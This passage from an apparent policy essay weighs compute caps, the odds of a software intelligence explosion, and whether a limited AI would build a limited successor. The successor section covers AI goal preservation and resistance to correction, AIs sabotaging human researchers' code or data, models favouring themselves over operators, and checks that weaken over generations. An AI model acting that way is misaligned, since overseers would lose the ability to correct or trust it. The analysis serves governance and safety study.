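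But stopping large training runs would not stop researchers from finding better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models, and estimated how much compute was used to develop each one. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, so a cap might block more future innovations than past ones. However, Barnett could count only the compute used for ideas known to work. A laboratory with eight chips might have the right idea but be unable to tell whether it would still work at full scale.

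AI could also speed up research during a pause. A ban on training new models leaves the existing ones running, and a company could use thousands of copies to develop better methods. If those methods let the same chips run more or smarter copies, research could accelerate without any new hardware.

### The software intelligence explosion

People call this possibility a software intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency (how much AI a given number of chips can provide) doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 1.4, each doubling of effort makes software about 2.6 (2^1.4) times as efficient.

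While humans do the research, they have to keep hiring to double the total research effort. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, every gain in efficiency adds to the workforce. Each doubling of total effort makes the AI researchers 2^*r* times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes 2 / 2^*r* times as long. Each doubling is therefore quicker than the last if *r* is above 1 and slower if *r* is below 1.

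For example, if the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 1.4, the next three take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. If *r* is 0.8, they take 6.9, 7.9 and 9.1 months. With *r* at 1.4, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 25 months. That can't happen, since there must be some limit to how much intelligence a chip can support, but the limit may be far above anything that exists now.

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They concluded that automating AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress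 into less than one.

None of these figures comes from research inside frontier companies, which is the research that matters most. Stockfish has excellent records, because its developers test every change over thousands of games, but chess programs may not resemble language models. For other fields, researchers have to guess how much effort went into the research from rough signs such as the number of people publishing. They also have to assume that *r* stays the same when AI replaces people, although it must fall eventually as the good ideas run out. The plausible range for *r* runs from well below 1 to well above it, so nobody should be confident about which side of 1 it is on.

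### Whether experiments hold research back

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need to test their ideas, and experiments take compute. If the chips were all busy, even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to wait a long time to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace compute, for example by designing better experiments or predicting their results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however much labour is added. The table assumes labour and compute matter equally at the start and compute stays fixed.

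| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, the top row. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, on the theory that useful experiments have to be nearly as big as the models themselves, the estimate fell to about zero, the bottom row. Whether the data support an explosion therefore depends on the model used, and Whitfill and Wu could not say which was right because they had only rough figures from four companies over a decade.

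The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers only need to train a model of some fixed ability, better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, so experiments spend less time waiting for compute. Better methods don't shorten that wait if every experiment has to use nearly as much compute as training a current frontier model.

Some methods help more at larger scale, which raises a related doubt. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In his invented example, the design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones four times as efficient. If researchers discover it while runs are small and measure its benefit years later, when runs are a thousand times larger, they credit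 the design with gains that depended on extra compute. That extra compute would not be available in a software explosion, so estimates of *r* based on such measurements are too high.

Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. In another example with made-up numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. They are 2.5 times as efficient when tested at the 2025 scale.

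That correction matters when *r* may be close to 1. Measured in doublings, 2.5 is about 76% of 3.3, so the same correction would lower an *r* of 1.4 to about 1.07 and an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.91. More frequent comparisons would make the correction smaller. Companies could settle the question by testing new methods at old scales and publishing the results, as Davidson asks them to do.

### What Anthropic measured in its own research

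Nobody can yet observe fully automated research, so the best evidence comes from companies where AI does part of it. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

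Such surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Tests of particular skills are more informative. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves much more room for improvement than a company's own code does, so real training runs did not become 52 times faster. But the test measures the ability to get more out of the same chips, and that ability weakens a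 compute limit.

Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in safety research. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, which supports the view that this research needs large experiments.

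Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked Claude for a better one using only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

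### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic's overall pace instead of particular skills. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

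The result depends partly on models the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's older models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, part of the acceleration would be measurement error.

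Anthropic had reached a similar figure itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In a confidential version of its risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version.

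The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling plausibly caused by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra also argues that AI must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Part of the growth in capability comes from larger training runs, and their growth did not speed up. If larger runs used to account for half of capability growth, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they accounted for a third, methods have to improve two and a half times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in methods. With methods improving two to three times as fast, labour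 has to rise by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit, because a company whose researchers suddenly have ten times as many ideas has a good reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research compute grew in step with AI's boost to labour, AI's labour would account for only 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration, and compute would account for the other 36%.

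This also implies that AI needed to make researchers only two to three times as productive, rather than Cotra's four to nine, because compute accounted for the rest of the gain.

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including the chips that serve customers. The amount spent on research is not public, and Tadepalli's result holds only if extra research compute was available without a steep rise in its price. If research compute was scarce, AI's share is closer to METR's figure. METR had access to data that Tadepalli did not, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for its 80%.

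Which explanation is right matters for restraint, because if labour alone drove the acceleration, holding research compute flat would do little to reverse it. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour ten times as productive speeds up research tenfold if compute grows with it, but only about three and a half times if compute stays flat. A cap on research compute would therefore still remove much of the speedup, but research would continue to accelerate.

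### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

Full automation requires AI to choose good research questions, and the evidence that it can is weaker. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Anthropic's summary of the figures, the time horizon was four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that.

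Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, progress sped up, from about one and a half doublings in the first year to three in the second. The raw figures show a slowdown, from four and a half doublings to three, because nearly three of the first year's doublings took place below 30 minutes, where they reflect little gain in ability.

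In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in its post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving exponentially at work that a computer can check, but lagged at work that takes judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

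People still do part of the research that AI can't, and by Amdahl's law that part limits the overall speed-up. Anthropic replies that great insights are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is true, AI can accelerate research a great deal without good judgement, as long as it has the compute to try many mediocre ideas. Research compute would then matter even more, because a laboratory with poor judgement has to run more experiments for each success.

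### Which limits still hold

Most existing laws and many proposals set a computing threshold for a single training run, the kind of limit that better methods weaken most. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually estimated more.

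California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of that year's Claude models would fall below that threshold, which is ten times the 10²⁵ threshold that Sacks called far too low.

Without its ban on research, even the much stricter treaty by Scher and colleagues would not hold for long. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ after 53 months if algorithmic efficiency improves at the 2024 rate, or after 31 months if it improves sixfold a year.

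Regulators could lower a threshold as methods improve. To keep up with a sixfold annual gain, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. By then it would cover many universities and small companies. A training threshold still helps identify who needs watching this year, but it can't hold back capability for long.

A cap on the total compute a company uses for research is harder to escape. It covers the experiments that produce better methods as well as the final training run, and a company can't avoid it by splitting a large run into small ones. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Methods have contributed more than the size of training runs, but much of the compute goes into finding those methods.

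How well the cap works depends on how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, which is still unsettled. If experiments have to be near the frontier in size, flat research compute would limit progress however many AI researchers a company had. If labour can replace compute easily, the cap would only delay progress. The cap also requires outsiders to see how a company divides its chips between research and customers, which is why the disclosure schemes matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting of this division, along with how much of the research AI performs.

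Limiting the total number of chips would avoid the need to distinguish AI research from other work. The same chips run the AI researchers, the experiments and the training, so fewer chips mean less of all three. But a limit on new chips would leave the existing ones in use, and the leading companies could keep growing for some time by renting or buying more of those from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. A freeze on production would stop their growth only once they held most of the world's chips.

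The 1.5% of chips that the AI Futures Project thinks governments might miss is between a seventh and a tenth of what OpenAI used. On the same figures, a covert project with all of those chips and equal access to new methods could, within one to two and a quarter years, match a company frozen at OpenAI's 2025 level of compute. The group's estimate of more than ten years is for gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, which is much harder. Inventing the methods would also take a covert project longer than reading about them.

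If *r* is well above 1 and AI can do without large experiments, no limit on compute is enough by itself, because the chips already in place could support a software explosion. Governments would then also have to control the research, as Scher and colleagues propose, or stop AI from doing it. If the need for experiments holds research back, a firm cap on research compute could slow frontier AI development for years. The evidence so far favours acting as if compute still matters. Anthropic has doubled its pace while its spending on compute grew fourfold a year, and nobody has yet seen AI research speed up this much on a fixed number of chips.

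## Would a limited AI build a limited successor?

Unlike a cap on compute, a limit on one AI system may disappear once developers let that system design the next one.

How likely a limited AI is to build a limited successor depends on the kind of limit. It may be a missing ability, such as not knowing how to make a biological weapon. It may be a disposition, meaning the system could do something but reliably declines. Or it may be an outside rule about who may train what, which people enforce regardless of what the system is like.

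### Why a missing ability comes back

A missing ability is the limit least likely to last, because somebody has to leave the same material out of every new model's training. Suppose an AI is told to build the most capable successor it can. It tries 20 mixtures of training data and keeps the one with the best test scores. If material on computer security makes a model even slightly better at programming, the winning mixture will probably contain some, even though nobody meant to restore the model's security skills. General skills can also make up for the missing material, as they seem to have done in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

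A model that knows no virology can't easily tell whether a successor it builds has learned some. People could instruct the builder to penalise the forbidden ability, but they would then be relying on its disposition to follow that instruction, or on their own tests.

### Why a system might protect its goals

There is an old argument that dispositions should last longer. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Thinking faster would improve its chess from then on, but even a subtle change to its goal would, by its present standards, spoil everything it did afterwards. The robot therefore has reason to make sure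 that later versions of itself still care about chess.

Omohundro allows a few exceptions. A system might adopt a desire for revenge because rivals who knew about it would be afraid to attack. In a later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that a system facing destruction may accept new goals if they preserve some of its old ones.

This argument helps restraint only if the limit is one of the system's own goals. If the limit gets in the way of those goals, Omohundro expects a capable system to treat it as a problem to solve. Even a system with a built-in revulsion to changing itself might build a proxy to do the work for it, and that proxy could be a successor. Whether the limit carries over therefore depends on exactly what the system is disposed to refuse. A model that will not hack into computers may still build one that will, unless it also refuses to build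 models that hack.

If training gives a model slightly wrong goals, the model has the same reason to preserve them, both by passing them on to its successor and by resisting people who try to correct them. Developers want limits that last through many generations and goals that people can still change, but nobody has shown how to get both reliably.

### Trusting a successor nobody can predict

Even a system that tries to pass on its limits has to judge whether it has succeeded. It cannot predict everything a smarter successor will do, because a successor it could predict completely would be no smarter than it is. Deep Blue's programmers faced a mild form of this problem when they could not foresee its moves against the chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Vingean reflection* explains that they still had good reason to believe it was trying to win, because they knew how it searched for moves.

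The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied how an AI could reason about smarter successors in this abstract way. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Lobian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) modelled "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named the general problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they doubted that real AI systems would rely entirely on formal proofs, but thought proofs were the best available model of abstract reasoning.

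Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The AI doesn't know which actions the successor will consider, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Since they share axioms, the AI would have to prove that its own proofs are always right.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that no consistent system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove all its own proofs correct. By the theorem, if such a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Suppose P is "releasing this virus is safe". An AI that could prove all its own proofs correct could prove "if I can prove that releasing this virus is safe, then it is safe", so it could also prove that releasing the virus is safe. It could prove every other statement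 the same way, true or false, which would make its proofs worthless.

The AI can still vouch for a successor with weaker axioms. But that successor can only vouch for one whose axioms are even weaker, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Other simple approaches fail because they let the AI trust its successors too much instead. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes one such failure, the "procrastination paradox", in which an AI puts off an important task forever. Each day's version reasons that it can wait because the next day's version will make sure the task gets done.

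According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, researchers have found partial solutions, but many of the same obstacles reappear in early attempts to replace proofs with probabilities. The general problem was still open in November 2024, when the post *Seeking collaborators* called for more work on tiling agents.

Today's models do not reason by formal proof, so Löb's theorem does not stop them from helping to build successors. But they can fall into a similar circularity. A model that approves its successor because the two reason alike will miss any flaw they share.

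Some researchers would avoid the problem by keeping part of the system fixed. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that self-modifying programs accept only changes proven to preserve chosen properties. A reply to *Seeking collaborators* suggests assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. Both ideas resemble a rule imposed from outside more than a disposition the successor inherits. Proofs also need exact statements, such as "this program never deletes that file", and nobody can yet state "this model will not seek power" that exactly.

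### Would an AI refuse to build one?

An AI may have a reason not to build a successor it cannot be sure of. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that more capable AI threatens the AIs that build it for the same reasons it threatens people.

In his example, training rewards an AI for making paper clips. It makes them by bending metal, so it comes to value bending. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The first AI now has a powerful rival for the world's metal. It could not have copied its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that it doesn't know how to read.

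Real systems pick up unintended goals like this. Salib describes one that learned to open locked chests in a setting with more chests than keys. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless.

Salib expects AI to be able to recognise the danger before it can improve itself, and to improve itself before it can align a successor, because each step seems harder than the last. He therefore predicts that, if AIs have any say, progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability. People would then have a chance to solve alignment before AI did. Anthropic also mentions that models might be wise enough to halt development.

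But the argument assumes that the AI has stable goals. A system whose aims depend on its latest instructions loses nothing if its successor has different aims, and a developer can instruct it to build one. The argument also assumes that the AI will act on what it foresees. Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain why an AI should fear more capable AI, yet later models have helped to speed up AI research. These later models may not be capable or independent enough to test his prediction, but they show that a model can understand the danger and still do the work.

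An AI could also improve itself in ways that barely affect its goals, such as running on faster chips. Salib accepts that this would be less risky for the AI, though he thinks a large increase in speed might still change its priorities.

Competition is a bigger difficulty, because restraint works only if every AI able to build a successor holds back. Suppose each has a 90% chance of declining, independently of the others. All of them decline 59% of the time if there are five, and 12% of the time if there are 20. Salib replies that there may be very few such AIs at first, and that they might cooperate better than people do, for example by showing each other their code. But an AI that expects to lose its place anyway resembles Omohundro's system facing destruction. If a rival's successor would serve none of the AI's goals, and its own successor would have a 30% chance of serving them, building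 is the better choice.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the contrary view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. They may not do so in ways people would like.

Relying on an AI's reluctance would be dangerous even if Salib is right. He suggests that AIs might also hold back human researchers by adding bugs to their code, spoiling their data or damaging their hardware. If they did, people would already have lost control. An AI would also stop being reluctant once it learned to align successors with itself, even if its goals were bad for people.

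### Experiments on what models pass on

In 2025, researchers reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined when this happens. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything other than such numbers, trained a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and tested it with 50 prompts, 100 times each.

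Before training, the student, a small Qwen model, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% when the researchers used Qwen's usual system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). In another version, the researchers trained the student with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's own.

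The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small add-on to a model. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the model's parameters.

This is weak evidence about deliberate succession. The teacher designed nothing, the traits were trivial, and developers train all of a frontier model's parameters during pretraining. But successors can learn from text that their predecessors write, and people who read that text might not find an unwanted trait in it. A limit passed on this way could also be fragile, holding under one prompt but not another.

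Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, come closer to testing deliberate design. They trained versions of five open-weight models, each on 1,200 short dialogues that gave one answer to what the model's "I" refers to. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. The researchers then asked each version to imagine that it had developed a more capable successor and to choose whom the successor would serve. These are the averages across the five models:

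| What the model learned to call "I" | Successor continues the model | Successor puts the model's orders first | Successor follows the human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A successor can share its maker's family, goal or preferences. The versions that identified with one of these gave the operator control less than half the time. When Hao and Ho let the models adjust the successor's training data, each version favoured its own idea of "I" in 67% to 88% of answers.

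The original models were less deferential in a scenario where they could give the successor either their own preferences or different ones. They chose their own in about 98% of answers. This might help restraint if those preferences include respect for limits, but it would also pass on any preferences that people later regretted.

These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, with one training run per version, and no model built anything. Models may also recognise which answer their makers want. For example, a test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the approved answer obvious by offering a choice between a successor that truly follows the developers' specification and one that only pretends to. Still, Hao and Ho changed how models said they would treat a successor without training them on limits or obedience, so developers could do the same by accident.

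### The odds over ten generations

Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. For illustration, suppose each successor has a 95% chance of inheriting a disposition to stay within limits, and the disposition never returns once lost. Its chance of surviving ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a check catches four in five failures and developers repair them, the failure rate falls from 5% to 1% per generation, and the chance of surviving ten generations rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

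Catching four in five may be optimistic. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its chatbot site and found that automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. Software bugs are different from lost limits, but the result shows that a useful check can still miss most of the problems it is meant to catch.

| Generations | No check | Check catches a third of failures | Check catches four in five |
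|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 87% | 96% |
| 10 | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| 26 | 26% | 41% | 77% |

If each model had to build the next, at most four generations would fit into a year with a 90-day waiting period, and at most 26 with a 14-day one.

These figures assume that failures are independent. They may not be, and sometimes that makes the disposition more likely to survive. If the 5% is the chance that the method of passing on limits is unsound, and a sound method works every time, the disposition has a 95% chance of surviving ten generations.

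A second check helps only if it catches failures the first one misses. Two independent checks that each catch 80% of failures together miss only 4%, which raises the chance of surviving ten generations from 90% to 98%. If both checks miss the same failures, the chance stays at 90%. This could easily happen if developers use the same model to build the successor, write its tests and review the results. Checks may also weaken as successors get better at evading them. If a check catches 80% of failures in the first generation and 8 percentage points fewer in each later one, the chance of surviving ten generations falls to about 75%.

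Flaws can also stay hidden until many systems fail together. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check whether an action is authorised. The goal was to make the programs run more efficiently without breaking the rules. One shortcut was to store an earlier permission and check again only when the user's access token changed. After four generations of programs had passed all the initial tests, the researchers introduced new rules, including one that let someone higher up withdraw permission without changing the token.

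Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 now allowed unauthorised actions, although the original programs still worked correctly. An estimate of the failure rate based on the first four generations would have been badly wrong. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted actions, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. These differences are some reason to use different models for building and checking.

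### What human approval would have to do

People who approve each generation can stop small failures from accumulating only if they judge every model by the original standard. Suppose they instead accept any successor that stays within its limits at least 98% as often as its predecessor did. After ten generations, the model might stay within its limits only 82% as often as the first one did, even though each drop was small enough to be accepted.

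They also have to repeat old tests when conditions change. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 48 longer searches in which the system chose programs by their recorded test scores. In 22 of them, it kept using an unsafe program after the rules changed, even though its archive contained a correct one. With updated scores, the system chose no program that was unsafe on the main tests, but three of the 48 still failed on new combinations of events.

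Rejecting a successor does not help if the model already in use has the same flaw. In 14 of Zhang and colleagues' trials, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe one running, while going back to the original restored safety. People who approve AI models would likewise need the power to withdraw the current model. They would also need either an older model that passes today's tests or a willingness to shut everything down.

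The starting point for repairs matters too. Zhang and colleagues had models repair the same 42 failed programs in two ways, by editing the failed version or by editing the original. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when models started from the failed version, compared with one when they started from the original. Programs could still improve under strict checking. In the main study, those that went through full checks were correct and more than 43% cheaper to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the checks.

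Frontier developers would find this much harder. Zhang and colleagues worked with small programs, exact rules and an original they knew to be correct. No developer has a frontier model that it knows to be safe in every situation, and returning to an older model could mean giving up months of progress.

People also need enough time to review each model. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. If reviewers have to keep up with the AI, approval may become the formality that Conitzer fears, with people agreeing to steps they no longer understand. Making the AI wait for reviewers slows development to a pace that people can manage.

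A requirement for human approval is imposed from outside, so it can work even if no AI passes its limits on to its successor. But approvers must be able to detect and stop training runs they have not approved. Otherwise, an AI or a company with access to chips elsewhere could build the next generation without asking.

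## Can countries check each other's restraint?

Rival countries need inspections to detect each other's unapproved training runs, because each government has to assume that the other may cheat with all the resources of a state. Inspectors would have to establish that a country has declared all its chips, that those chips are used only for permitted work, and that nobody is doing forbidden research elsewhere.

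### Following chips from the factory

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of them, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Inspectors in these factories could list every new chip and follow it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will remain so for some years.

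Chips are more likely to go missing after they leave the factory. The United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China, and CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine those restrictions. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s at 2025 prices, but one nonprofit can't have found every shipment. A treaty could do better than export controls because both governments would be watching for missing chips. To help them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry that records where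 each chip goes.

Inspectors also need to know that installed chips stay where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several checks that could be working within about a year. One measures how long a chip takes to answer messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Another check requires the owner to send back specific chips, chosen at random, at short notice. If 5% of a data centre's chips were missing, a request for 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

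Site visits are more reliable, but they can fail too. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels after shipping the real ones to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who shows them around and test whether the machines work.

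### Finding chips that nobody declared

Tracking new chips does not cover chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total, so they reject the argument that chips already sold will soon be too small a share to matter.

Paper records are the best place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip) to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a fuller search to trace much of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

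Inspectors could not find a small hidden stock of AI chips just by subtracting the known chips from estimated total sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the true figure could be higher or lower than a typical sales estimate by a factor of about 1.5, so inspectors would need the manufacturers' own records.

Countries could also look for each other's data centres by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images can usually reveal a data centre with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and has unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and a data centre with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

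### What 1.5% of the world's chips could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could account for 98.5% of chips, but the remaining 1.5% could still fill a large data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5% would be 300,000. That is as much as Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Anthropic agreed to rent all of. It is also about half of what SpaceXAI was using at that time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The world's stock tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, 1.5% would now be 900,000.

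An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The table assumes that hidden chips run at half that speed. It compares their output with the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose and with 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the 2025 stock | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | If all in one place |
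|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 12 days | 3 years | Looks like an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 28 hours | 4 months | Usually visible to satellites unless disguised |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3 hours | 12 days | Difficult to disguise |
| 300,000 | 1.5% | 1 hour | 4 days | Needs about 300 megawatts |

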